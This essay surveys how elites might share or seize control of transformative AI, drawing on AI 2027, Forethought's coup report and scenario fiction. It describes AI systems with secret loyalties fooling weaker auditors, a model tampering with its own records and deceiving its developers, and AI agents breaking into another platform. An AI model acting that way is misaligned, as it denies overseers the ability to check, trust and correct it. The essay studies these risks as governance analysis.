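# Power-sharing among elites after transformative AI: oligarchy, dictatorship or dispersed power

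## What a power-sharing truce over AI would be, and who might make one

A power-sharing truce over artificial intelligence (AI) is a hypothetical agreement in which the people who control the strongest AI systems divide control among themselves instead of fighting each other for all of it. Nobody has announced such a pact. Researchers in AI governance and writers of AI scenarios discuss the idea because a handful of people, at a few companies and in a few governments, may come to command systems stronger than any rival's, and would then have to decide how to deal with each other. Political theorists have asked the same question about generals, nobles and party leaders for much longer.

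### The main terms

Transformative AI means AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, for example by doing most of the work of clerks, engineers and soldiers. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) predicted that the effects of superhuman AI would exceed those of the Industrial Revolution within a decade. Their forecast appears in *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of how they think AI could plausibly develop. Superintelligence is a more demanding term, meaning AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

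An elite consists of the people whose positions let them regularly affect major political outcomes. It includes heads of government, generals and the heads of very large firms, but not people whose only influence is one vote among millions.

Oligarchy is rule by a small group in which no member can overrule all the others, such as three company heads who settle everything by majority vote. Dictatorship here means rule by one person whom no colleague or institution can check, such as a president whose AI-run police obey him alone. Political scientists often use the word more broadly, for all non-democratic rule, including oligarchies. Under the definitions used here, a group is an oligarchy only if its strongest member loses when everyone else opposes him.

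Rulers of either kind have so far needed a ruling coalition, the people whose support keeps them in power. A military ruler's coalition usually includes the officers who command the troops around the capital.

### Why a promise to share is hard to believe

Suppose two rival generals each command half of an army and together control a country whose wealth is 100. A civil war would destroy 20 and give each general an even chance of winning the remaining 80, so war is worth 40 to each. A peaceful, equal split is worth 50 to each, so both prefer it.

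Now suppose General A expects enough new recruits next year to raise his chance of victory to 80%. War will then be worth 64 to him, more than his half share under peace. Even if he sincerely promises today never to attack, General B has no reason to rely on the promise, because A will gain by breaking it and no court can enforce it. B can expect 40 if he strikes first, but only 16 if he waits for A to attack. So B strikes, and both generals do worse than they would have done under the deal they both wanted.

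This is the commitment problem, in which a party cannot make a believable promise because it will later gain by breaking its word and nobody can punish it for doing so. A shift in strength that both generals can foresee is enough to cause it, even if neither is greedy or dishonest.

Without the recruits, the odds are even and an attack is worth 40 to each general, less than the 50 he already has, so neither breaks the deal. Theorists call such a deal a self-enforcing agreement, one that each party keeps without an outside enforcer because breaking it would leave that party worse off. Driving on the agreed side of the road is an everyday example. Political scientists have built formal models of when pacts among rulers are self-enforcing.

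Rivals over AI might face a worse version of the generals' problem, since one party's systems could improve quickly without the others seeing it. Each rival could also subvert the others' forces. *AI-enabled power grabs*, a briefing from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that an AI system could have secret loyalties, meaning that it is built to serve one person or group while appearing to serve others. It cites an experiment in which Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, trained models with hidden triggers that survived standard safety training. Anthropic was not testing loyalties to a person, so the experiment only suggests that somebody could build them.

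### What there would be to divide

The generals could divide an army by counting battalions, but control over AI is harder to divide because it has at least five parts, and only some of them can be counted.

Authority over the model specification is the hardest thing to divide. A model specification is the set of written rules for how an AI system should behave and whose orders it should follow. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that OpenAI calls its version the Spec and Anthropic calls its version the Constitution. A model has one specification, so two partners cannot take half each. They can share the right to change it, by requiring every partner's signature or by giving the text to a joint committee like the one that appears later in Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario. But a model may not follow its written rules, and Kokotajlo and colleagues judged in 2025 that nobody could yet look inside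 a model well enough to confirm that it had adopted them. A partner who approves the wording therefore still has to trust whoever trains the model.

Access to the strongest models works differently, because an owner can share it without losing their own. A model is essentially a file of numbers, so several parties can each hold a complete copy, but nobody can reliably take a copy back. An owner who instead lets partners use the model over a network can still cut them off. 80,000 Hours recommends spreading capabilities among several parties as a check on power grabs, but notes that wide distribution brings its own dangers.

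Computing power is the closest thing to battalions because chips and data centres have a location and an owner, and partners can count and inspect them. Partners can also seize this hardware, which favours whoever controls the territory where it sits. The firm that trains a model may depend on computers that others own. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and related infrastructure. Its suppliers would have leverage in any bargain because they could withhold computing power.

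Partners could divide AI-run forces, such as drones or automated cyber units, among themselves, but each would then keep the means to attack. Alternatively, they could require several people to approve any serious action, a safeguard that 80,000 Hours proposes for military AI. No partner could then attack alone, but a single partner could also block the common defence.

Income is the easiest thing to divide, since it can be split to the dollar, and it can be shared without sharing control. According to OpenAI's web page *Our structure*, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held 26% of the company after its October 2025 restructuring, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation alone appoints the board. A truce could likewise pay some partners well but give them no say. Those partners couldn't be sure the payments would last, because the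 people with the models and the weapons could stop them.

### Who might make a truce, and who holds control now

80,000 Hours describes three routes to an AI-enabled seizure of power, led respectively by insiders at an AI company, military commanders, and political leaders. The same people are the obvious parties to a truce. Company heads would bring the models, a president would bring lawful command of the armed forces, and security officials would bring intelligence and the loyalty of their agencies. Boards of directors matter because they can dismiss a company head, and legislatures matter because they write the laws and approve spending. Rival states with their own AI projects would be outside any domestic pact and could upset it.

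No AI system in use at the end of 2026 has yet transformed society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. But the bargaining would start from who formally controls the most capable ones, the frontier systems. At two leading American developers, according to the documents, corporate bodies run by a few people hold that control.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing required before a company sells shares to the public, describes two centres of control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake, elects and removes a majority of the directors. The Tech Portal counted four of seven after the shares began trading on 19 November. The seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. Neither holding carries any right to income. Financial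 Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each continuing founder has one vote on how to cast the joint 50.1%, so the chief executive, Dario Amodei, cannot cast it alone. This is a small-scale example of shared control, backed by courts and contract law.

The balance between the two centres is less settled than the percentages suggest. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly and must work through the board. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing to mean that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, though he expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left.

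The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI's operating company and can replace them at any time. The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), a memorandum of understanding that set conditions for the restructuring, preserves this control for as long as the Foundation holds a special class of stock. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that Delaware's Attorney General obtained a further commitment that the Foundation's safety committee may halt a model's release even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally asked for a delay and had met no pushback, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring.

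The weak point is that the overseers and the overseen are largely the same people. The advocacy page *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) records that only two of the Foundation's 11 directors sit only on its board, and the second, Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help with oversight. Formal control is also worth little while the company doesn't know what its models are doing. Not For Private Gain notes that when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the company took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

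Other developers also concentrate voting power. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) traced Anthropic's share classes partly to the structures Zuckerberg and Musk use at Meta and SpaceX. Musk's AI company, xAI, is now part of SpaceX.

Governments have less leverage over AI companies than one might expect. State attorneys general won real concessions from OpenAI, but President Trump's agreement with six technology executives is voluntary. It commits their companies to work with independent auditors, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Congress could demand more, but company insiders are already spending to influence who gets elected to it. Reuters reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to a political group that opposes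 restrictive AI rules and is active in at least 48 congressional races. OpenAI describes the gift as personal.

### The founders' quarrel of 2017

OpenAI's founders faced the commitment problem almost a decade ago, while they were still training programs to play video games. Their emails became public through Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of breaking its promise to remain a nonprofit. OpenAI (2024) published a long selection to defend itself, so the choice of emails and the commentary favour it. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports that the key passage is also among the emails from the court case.

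OpenAI's founders at first feared Google. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* opens with a May 2015 letter in which Sam Altman told Musk that if AI was coming anyway, someone other than Google should build it first. In 2016 Musk worried about an "AI dictatorship" under Google's laboratory DeepMind, according to Tom's Hardware. In 2017 the founders concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at or above human level in every area, would require billions of dollars' worth of computing power. They began to negotiate over a for-profit company, and started to fear one another.

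Musk wanted more than half of the equity and the post of chief executive. In mid-September he proposed a board on which he would appoint four members and his partners Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever would hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as other investors and independent directors joined. On a board of sixteen, his four seats would carry a quarter of the votes. But a new director could join only if all but one of the sitting directors agreed, so any two could block an appointment. Musk's four appointees could therefore have kept him in control, a problem the emails do not discuss.

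Sutskever and Brockman replied on 20 September that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to absolute control. They feared that he would keep it "despite current intent to the contrary". Like General B, they accepted that Musk meant what he said but would not rely on it. Musk had told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power, but they thought that once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter far more than any individual and a threat to leave would carry little weight. They also had doubts about Altman, and asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him when his stated reasons kept changing.

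Musk answered nine minutes later that he had had enough. He stopped his funding until the others committed to stay, left the board in February 2018 and founded xAI in 2023. We cannot infer from one quarrel, among people who could still leave and compete, how a truce among the holders of far stronger systems would go. But these insiders saw the difficulty early and failed to negotiate a solution. A court did not provide the missing enforcement either. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reports that a jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 because he had sued too late, without deciding whether OpenAI had broken its promise, and that he announced an appeal.

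### Three outcomes in dispute

Some writers expect that a small group could divide control of transformative AI and keep it divided. This would produce a durable oligarchy, perhaps even lock-in, an arrangement that is almost impossible to reverse. Others, including researchers who study AI-enabled coups, think shared control would last only until one partner pulled ahead and took sole power. A third camp holds that legislatures, courts, the public and rival states can keep enough control over AI to leave power dispersed.

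Much of the disagreement is about whether partners can hold one another to a pact when any of them might secretly gain a decisive lead. Some past pacts collapsed into one-man rule and others lasted for generations, and the camps disagree about which kind a pact over AI would resemble. They also disagree about whether an AI system could be the enforcer that the two generals lacked, for instance a model whose specification forbids it to help any partner against the rest. Those who hope for dispersed power have to explain why rulers would go on sharing it if they no longer needed soldiers, workers or taxpayers. Those who would settle for a stable oligarchy have to show that everyone outside it would live better under several rulers than under one.

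## The case that a small group could share control and keep it

A small ruling group can lose power to people outside it or to one of its own members. Those who expect a durable oligarchy think AI could guard against both. If AI systems did the work of soldiers, police and officials, outsiders would have no way to overthrow the group, and rules written into those systems could stop any member from using them against the others. Some oligarchies have lasted without AI, including that of the Venetian nobles, who ruled for centuries, but they depended on people who could change sides.

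### The Oversight Committee

Kokotajlo and colleagues give the most detailed picture of such a group, in a scenario with two endings. In the "slowdown" ending, a fictional American company called OpenBrain finds in late 2027 that its best model has been deceiving it. The company shuts the model down and builds a weaker one that people can understand better, while its Chinese rival catches up. To protect OpenBrain's shrinking lead, the President closes the AGI projects of the five next-best American companies under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. OpenBrain buys most of their computing power, and its share of the world's AI-relevant total rises from 20% to 50%.

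The heads of those companies could have sued, but they accept token payments because they also get places in the merged project. This is like the two generals combining their armies under joint command. They would no longer have to fear that the other's army was growing faster, but each would have to fear that the other might seize the combined force.

The committee that runs the project has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. A few people in the project fantasise about taking over the world, and they have respectable reasons. An executive reasons, like General B, that the President may soon order the AIs to obey him personally, so somebody must act first. The President could reason the same way about the chief executive, whom nobody elected. Nobody acts on this reasoning, because some have scruples and others fear that their allies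 would lose their nerve or that the AIs would betray them.

The committee then adopts rules to restrain its members. Kokotajlo and colleagues state the purpose of only the rule on logs, but the dangers they describe make the other rules easy to interpret.

The full committee must approve any change to the model specification. The old specification was vague but seemed to put the company's leaders at the top of the chain of command. A chief executive could have added a line telling the AIs to obey him alone, or a President could have demanded one. If "full committee" means every member, any member can now veto such a line.

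A would-be dictator might leave the specification unchanged and order the AIs, for example, to lock his colleagues out of the data centres. The specification therefore ranks orders that the committee has formally approved above those of any individual leader. His colleagues can overrule him if they learn of his order in time to meet.

The specification also says that AIs shouldn't help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs. Each model helps to build the next, so without this rule a chief executive could tell the current model to make its successor secretly loyal to him. Kokotajlo and colleagues think such an order would probably be legal, so a model that merely obeyed the law might carry it out.

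Finally, all members, their staff and their AI assistants can read the logs of all use of the models. The stated aim is to stop any member from getting superintelligent help in plotting against the rest. Two members could still conspire in private, but without the models' help. The rule exempts consumers' conversations to protect their privacy, since consumers don't yet have the most powerful models.

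Together these rules reduce how much the members have to trust one another's promises, but the members still have to trust the AIs. At first that is fairly easy, because the new model reasons in readable English and a hidden loyalty would probably show. Its successors are harder to check. By early 2028 the best model is transparent only to the model before it, and by April the human researchers can't keep up at all. A member who wanted to be sure that nobody had corrupted the system would have to rely on a chain of AIs, each checking the next.

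The 2028 presidential election tests the rules. OpenBrain's model could be the best campaign adviser in the world, and committee members support different candidates. The logs prevent anyone from getting its advice secretly. Some members argue that the sitting government should be able to ask the model which policies people want, and others reply that its opponents could make the same argument. They agree to give both major parties equal access, partly from idealism and partly because somebody might otherwise go to the press. Although the committee includes the President and several of his allies, and few supporters of the opposition candidate, enough members vote to keep the election fair.

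People outside the committee get much less protection. The model released to the public has undisclosed instructions to improve people's opinion of AI. When voters ask who controls the AIs, the Vice President, who is running for President, mentions a group of experts without giving details. The committee's members ask whether anything should stop it from becoming too power-hungry, but they mostly avoid answering.

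### Why the committee would have to choose

In an appendix called "So who rules the future?", Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that the committee could not hold all the hard power indefinitely while leaving democratic politics mostly alone. AI would be so cheap that ordinary people could use it to find out who really ran their country, and they would demand that power back. The committee could prevent this by allowing the public only AIs that hid the truth, but Kokotajlo and colleagues count that as subverting democracy. Eventually the members would have to surrender their power or use AI to keep it. If they chose to keep it, they could probably do so for as long as they liked.

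A committee whose AIs ran the government, industry and the armed forces might give up control if its members disagreed. Suppose several members plot to subvert democracy and a colleague tells Congress. Congress could do little against a united committee, but when the committee is split, neither faction has the AIs to itself and Congress has real influence. Congress demands control, and members who don't want to defend the undemocratic side in public begin to concede. Because Congress is larger, it is more likely to include people who care about outsiders, and power could spread from there to the public. If some legislators wanted to seize power themselves, others might delay them until the next election.

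The committee would keep power if its ambitious members prevailed over the others. Some powerful people would have no moral objection to this. Others may have broken the law while gaining power and fear that superintelligent investigators would find out if they lost control. The AI might also offer them a nonviolent plan that was almost certain to succeed, perhaps one that kept elections going but steered public opinion. They could outvote or purge members who objected, or offer them a somewhat larger share of power to go along.

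The possibility of a purge weakens the case for a stable oligarchy. A member's veto over the specification gives him little protection if his colleagues can order the AIs to shut him out, and Kokotajlo and colleagues leave open how many votes such an order would need. An earlier version of the committee decided its most important question, whether to slow down, by six votes to four. If six members can remove four, then four of the remaining six can later remove two. The appendix gives good reasons to think a group could hold on to power against the public, but weaker reasons to think its members would keep sharing that power.

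Kokotajlo and colleagues expect the decisive struggle in 2028, around the time superintelligence arrives. The AI could already predict the likely outcome, so the members would have no reason to wait for the public to notice. By 2030 all of them would probably know whether their hold on power was secure, even if nobody else did. If so, protests or elections in the 2030s would come too late to decide the matter. An early forecast could also provoke the fight, because it would put the likely loser in General B's position.

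### How long a pact could last

Most regimes in history have fallen within a few generations. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that a regime built on AGI could last far longer. They assume only human-level AI, able to do any relevant job at least as well and as cheaply as a person, and make three claims about what such AI would allow.

They first claim that people could preserve detailed goals indefinitely without losing any information. Writing preserves words, but we can't ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think about a new technology. We could ask a stored AI that had learned the views of an institution's founders, or perhaps a digital copy of a founder's mind. Keeping several copies protects the data. If each copy of a stored 0 or 1 has an independent 1% chance of corruption, a majority of three copies will be wrong about once in 3,400 cases,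 and a majority of five about once in 100,000. Fires and earthquakes can damage many copies at once, so the institution would also keep copies in distant places.

They next claim that, with enough investment, an institution run by AGI could go on pursuing those goals faithfully until an outside force stopped it or the goals themselves required it to stop. But its AIs would have to keep learning about the world, and learning might change what they value. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could start a fresh copy of the original AI whenever it faced an unfamiliar decision, or brief several copies in different ways and compare their answers. It could also reset and test its working AIs often and, in the extreme case, forbid any philosophy or technical progress that might change their minds. Partners in a pact could use fresh copies to settle what the pact meant, rather than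 relying on whichever partner was strongest at the time.

The last claim is the most relevant to a truce. If the great majority of the world's powers, economic and military, founded an institution of this kind and armed it against outside threats, it could pursue its aims for at least millions of years. To support this, Finnveden and colleagues go through the things that have ended past regimes:

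- Foreign armies have toppled many governments, but an institution that included most of the world's military power would have no strong enemy outside it.
- Authoritarian rulers die and their successors change course, whereas AIs can be copied and need not die.
- New technologies have favoured new groups and values, but a newcomer would have trouble overtaking an institution that already had as many loyal AIs as it wanted.
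- Soldiers and officials have joined coups, or have stood aside and let them succeed. Loyal AIs doing the same jobs would do neither.

Surveillance would be affordable too. Finnveden and colleagues calculate that assigning a separate AI watcher to every person would use only a small fraction of a post-AGI economy. They think much less surveillance would probably be enough, perhaps only what is needed to stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, or from leaving to settle space without permission.

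They regard the arguments about storing goals and resisting outsiders as solid. They are less sure that an institution could keep its AIs' values from drifting, because they cannot identify every possible cause of drift.

A pact among most of the world's powers would satisfy the condition in Finnveden and colleagues' last claim, but they think reaching agreement would be a much bigger obstacle than finding the resources to keep the pact stable. To make agreement easier, they suggest that partners with different aims could design an AI that represented all of them and give it the military means to enforce their compromise. The American and Chinese systems do this with a treaty in Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario. The partners also would not have to settle everything at the start. They could make their arrangement safe for a few decades and use that time to make it safe for centuries.

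Rulers might want a stable power-sharing arrangement even if they didn't care about the distant future. AGI could compress the wars and upheavals of several generations into a few years, so people who hoped to keep their positions, or just to live out their natural lives, would need unusually stable institutions. They would also be very rich, and people who have more money than they can spend may care more about keeping it than about getting more. This argument is weaker for a ruler who cares about rank, since only one person can be first.

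But these arguments don't favour several rulers over one. The same methods could preserve a dictator's orders or a constitution. Finnveden and colleagues say an institution could, for example, preserve the goal that civilisation should make its decisions democratically. If they are right, whoever holds control when the methods become available could keep it, so whether an oligarchy lasts depends on whether its members still share power by then. Loyal AIs would remove the danger of disloyal guards, but a member who could change whom the AIs obey would still be a threat to the others.

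### When no company leads

In the 2025 scenario, OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its competitors, so their heads are in a weak bargaining position. In a follow-up scenario from early 2026, written with the same team's help, OpenBrain has two American rivals, Elaris Labs and NeuroMorph, which start 2027 only one month behind.

The heads of these companies have more to trade. OpenBrain begins to pull ahead, and a leaked memo warns that its best model is working against the company. Elaris and NeuroMorph respond by merging. NeuroMorph's shareholders get 40% of the combined firm, its chief executive becomes the firm's president, and both sides adopt Elaris's model. Courts can enforce this power-sharing deal under contract law, at least while they still matter more than AIs.

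Close competitors can also check each other. The US government has the Elaris and OpenBrain models test one another for hidden aims. The results are ambiguous because OpenBrain's model has already tampered with its own records and tries to cast suspicion on its rival. The President shuts down OpenBrain's model anyway, because experts judge it more likely than not to be untrustworthy. Shutting down a model is less drastic when another company has one that can carry on the work.

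Even so, the companies don't stay independent. American intelligence discovers that China has moved ahead, and the President decides to combine the American projects. He has to choose whether Elaris or OpenBrain will absorb the other, and he makes OpenBrain sell most of its computing power to Elaris. A new Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders then takes over decisions that matter for national security.

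The two scenarios reach similar committees from different starting points. Several strong companies give more people a claim to a seat, but they also give the President more power, because he decides which company survives. OpenBrain goes from first place to losing most of its computing power in about two months. Real executives who saw such a decision coming might not accept it so quietly, and they would need to resist before the government chose.

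### A new elite

An elite of this kind could also emerge without a presidential order. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes how markets and security policy might produce one. Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, begins with a television story in which a superintelligent yogurt gains control of the United States. He suggests that the yogurt stands for the economic and political elite that AI will create, rather than for AI itself as most viewers would assume, and that we should ask who will control the people who control the AI.

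In Carvalho's account, governments that want growth and fear foreign rivals give AI companies their own, looser set of laws. These laws help the companies buy up other industries, such as energy and logistics. Because AI also matters for national security, the companies become partly public and join the security state. Company heads and security officials, the same kinds of people who sit on the fictional committee, end up running one system together. They could punish a country by cutting off its access to AI, which Carvalho compares to a national strike.

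Two further changes would make this elite harder to remove. It would need other people less, since AI and robots could do their work and fight its wars. Ordinary people might also become less capable, because they would have less reason to learn skills that machines already had. Carvalho thinks the closest precedent is what colonialism did to indigenous societies.

All this bears more on whether outsiders could take power back than on whether members of the elite would stay on good terms. A group that fears nobody below it has lost one of its reasons to stay united. Carvalho also notes that the growth of the companies' power depends on how hard it is to catch up with the best models. If newcomers could do so cheaply, a closed circle of owners would be hard to maintain, so he sees competition policy as a critical remedy. He expects the new economy to be based mainly in the United States and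 China, which suggests two elites rather than one.

### How far to trust the scenarios

The main objection to this case is that it consists of forecasts and thought experiments. No group has ever ruled through AI, so nobody has observed one keeping or losing power. Finnveden and colleagues discuss what would be feasible and say little about what is likely. Carvalho explores a "tail risk", a very bad outcome that may well be improbable. Kokotajlo and colleagues call much of their scenario guesswork and say it becomes much more uncertain after 2026, which is before the committee in their scenario exists.

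They wrote the slowdown ending after the one that seemed most plausible to them, in which the AIs escape human control and kill nearly everyone. For the slowdown ending, they went back to the same branching point and looked for the most likely path on which humans stayed in charge. The committee therefore belongs to a story they designed to turn out better. They don't recommend this ending, they reject many of its characters' choices, and they think its assumptions about how easily people could make AI safe are optimistic.

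This scenario can still be useful as a list of what a committee would need: AIs that really follow their specification, logs that nobody can evade, and members willing to pool their computing power before any of them has won. Researchers can study each requirement separately. But a scenario cannot show that real people would keep the rules, because its characters find a way around them only if the writers invent one.

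Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the ending as muddling through with luck, intense technical effort and "virtuous people winning power struggles". A self-enforcing agreement would hold even among people who were not virtuous, so the committee's rules are not self-enforcing if its restraint depends on who sits on it.

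## The case that shared control would end in one-person rule

The committee in Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario holds together because enough of its members restrain themselves. A member who didn't would still have to overthrow the others, which in the past has usually meant persuading soldiers and officials to take his side. People who expect shared control to end in dictatorship argue that AI could make such support unnecessary, both for overthrowing the other members and for ruling afterward.

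*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes this argument at length. The report, from the AI strategy research institute Forethought, is about coups against states, including established democracies, and doesn't discuss truces. But it considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects the people most likely to attempt such a coup. The same people would be making any truce, and methods that work against a state should also work against a partner.

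### Why rulers have needed allies

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse to obey. Forethought calls their reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders a crucial check on power throughout history. This reluctance also protects the weaker partners in a truce, because if a president sends troops to arrest the general he governs with, some may side with the general. The political scientist Milan Svolik's model of dictatorship centres on a similar threat, rebellion by the ruler's allies.

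Refusal to cooperate can also undo a coup that has already succeeded. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a 2025 podcast interview, Davidson gives the example of Ghana. Officers there took power by force, but they couldn't run the country without everyone else's cooperation, and discontent was so widespread that they ended up handing power back to a more democratic government.

Davidson also draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how a small part of an army can defeat the rest. Most soldiers want to be on the winning side and don't want to fight each other. So the plotters capture a radio station and announce that they have already won. If nobody contradicts them, even soldiers who preferred the old government conclude that everyone else has accepted the new one. This makes coups easier than they look, but the plotters still can't be sure how thousands of people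 will react. In mature democracies, the odds of success are so poor that few officers try.

AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials would make seizing power much less risky, because whoever trained it would determine its loyalties. Davidson told AXRP that he knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to seize power. A manufacturer would need soldiers to operate the weapons and the other manufacturers to join in. An AI company could supply weapons that operated themselves, and it might have no serious competitors.

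### How one partner could escape the others

Forethought identifies three risk factors: AI workforces that are openly loyal to an institution's leaders, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. All three require AI far more capable than what existed when its report appeared. Open and secret loyalties also matter most once governments and armed forces use AI in important jobs.

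A head of state who wanted an openly loyal AI workforce could ask for one, arguing that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief, as soldiers do, and that a foreign rival's progress left no time for debate. Forethought imagines armed robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, with no clear instructions for when the two conflict. Davidson thinks such obedience would violate the intention of the US Constitution, but he isn't confident that the text forbids it.

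Suppose five partners agree that one of them will command the armed forces. While human officers run those forces, the other four can appeal to the officers if he abuses his position. Once AI has replaced the officers, the four have nobody to appeal to, and his command no longer depends on other people's cooperation. He may have gained this control without ever breaking the agreement, because each replacement looked like ordinary modernisation. Davidson thinks openly loyal military AI could be enough for a coup on its own.

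Secret loyalties in AI models would help a partner with less formal authority, especially the head of an AI company. He could have each generation of models pass a hidden loyalty to the next, until models loyal to him worked in ministries and armies that had never agreed to serve him. Dividing the armed forces among the partners would then not protect the others. If five partners each received a fifth of the drones, the one whose company had built the AI that flew them might still command them all.

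AI advice would be unreliable too. Forethought says that secretly loyal systems could mislead their master's opponents, or perform badly for everyone except him. If a partner asked his AI whether the truce was still safe, the AI might secretly be working for his rival. Forethought judged in 2025 that it would be very hard to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing, because this kind of deception was still easy to discover and the training took a lot of technical work. Both obstacles could be temporary, since more advanced AIs could hide a loyalty better and do the technical work themselves.

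Exclusive access is dangerous even if every AI is loyal to its proper owner. Partners with equally good systems could keep one another in check, but Forethought expects access to become more concentrated. Rising costs, government centralisation and AI's contribution to research could leave one project far ahead. The leaders of that project might keep the best models for themselves and hide how good those models were. General B could see General A's recruits, but a partner in an AI truce might not learn that another had grown stronger until that strength was used against him.

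Davidson told AXRP that it was much less clear whether exclusive access would be enough by itself. He thinks its most obvious use would be to get loyal AI into the armed forces, by political manoeuvre or by stealth. The three risk factors are therefore most dangerous together, and a partner who gained one could more easily gain the others.

### The motive to move first

A partner with the means to take over might prefer to share power but could still persuade himself not to. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, the executive and the President each worry about leaving the AIs under the other's control, and neither calls his own plan a seizure of power. The executive intends to act now and "figure out the rest later", while the President would start with an order reasserting democratic authority.

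The example of the two generals shows how little suspicion this takes. Power is worth 100, a struggle destroys 20 of that, and an equal share under the truce is worth 50. Suppose neither side is growing stronger, but surprise gives whoever moves first a 60% chance of winning the remaining 80. Moving first is then worth 48 and being attacked is worth 32. Since both are less than 50, two partners who trusted each other would keep the truce.

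If one partner thinks there is a probability *p* that the other is about to attack, waiting is worth 50(1 − *p*) + 32*p*, or 50 − 18*p*. This falls below 48, the value of attacking, once *p* is greater than one in nine. So a partner who is almost 90% sure of the other's good faith will still attack if he cares only about his own share and moving first forestalls the other's plan. The other partner can do the same sum, which gives both of them more reason to worry. If AI raises the first mover's chance of winning to 65%, attacking is worth 52, and such a partner will attack even if he trusts the other completely.

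The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why secrecy matters so much. When troop movements are visible, one partner can reassure the other by keeping his troops in barracks. Reassurance is harder when the hostile act would be a hidden change to an AI model.

Taking power would not make the winner's friends safe either. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that a new dictator could replace even the loyalists who had helped him, since an AI security service would be more dependable than people who might betray him. Earlier dictators had to keep rewarding their supporters because they still needed them. If four partners combined to remove a fifth, none could count on still being needed, and each would have to wonder who would be removed next. People who understood this should be reluctant to join a plot, but their reluctance would stop only a plotter who needed their help.

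### A company head who takes power quietly

Alex Kastner's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025) is a story about a plotter who needs almost no one's help. The AI Futures Project released it after publishing Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario. The chief executive of the fictional company OpenBrain fears that the government will push him aside once it understands what his AI can do. He has a model make the company's future AIs secretly loyal to him, and puts off deciding whether to use them.

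The President creates an oversight committee that decides by vote, and the executive loses his special access. But this comes too late, because the committee's AI already works for him. When other members consider grabbing more power, the AI exaggerates the risks and they drop the idea. After the government merges the rival American projects into OpenBrain, the heads of those projects believe they have a share of control. Some of them distrust the executive and insist on having their own AIs audit his. The audit finds nothing, because OpenBrain's AI can fool the weaker ones, and the rest of the committee dismisses the complaints as envy. The executive ends up ruling the country, with the President as a powerless figurehead.

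The committee in this story keeps meeting and voting long after its members have stopped sharing power. A member of a real committee would also struggle to tell a working truce from a sham.

Members of the AI Futures Project guess that, if humanity avoids a takeover by AI itself, there is a 2% to 20% chance that a chief executive will use AI to become dictator. Someone who thought an AI takeover had a 50% chance would have to halve those figures, to between 1% and 10% overall. The team's estimate rises if it also counts a group seizing power together, so we cannot infer from the range whether a dictatorship is more likely than an oligarchy.

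The story depends on narrower assumptions. It assumes that developers can give AIs the goals they intend, but that nobody can reliably check which goals an AI has. It also assumes that one company and one country are well ahead, and that the company's leader wants power badly enough to take it. The AI Futures Project admits that the two assumptions about goals are in tension, because a developer who can't check an AI's goals can't easily know whether the AI has the intended ones.

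In a note on a repost of the story, Kastner calls it one of a few that seem about equally likely. One reader of the repost doubted that covert manipulation by an AI somewhat less gifted at politics than the fictional one would raise a chief executive's odds of becoming dictator more than tenfold. The reader thought the starting odds were so low that he would probably fail even after a tenfold increase. Odds of one to a thousand, for instance, would rise only to one to a hundred. The reader had little confidence in this estimate, and nobody has the data to settle it.

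### Superintelligence and liberal democracy

Michael Dickens reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a villain or a detailed plot. In *By strong default ASI will end liberal democracy*, he argues that liberal democracy depends on a balance of power in which no individual can do too much damage. He argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would end that balance, even if it did exactly what its controllers wanted and even if a democracy built it first.

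He imagines that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, builds the first superintelligence and that the head of the programme decides to seize power. The President could send the army, but the superintelligence could defeat it. Congress could order DARPA to hand over control, but would be even less able than the President to enforce the order. Democracy would survive only as long as the head of the programme allowed it. A power-sharing pact would be just as vulnerable, since a vote by the partners is no easier to enforce than an act of Congress.

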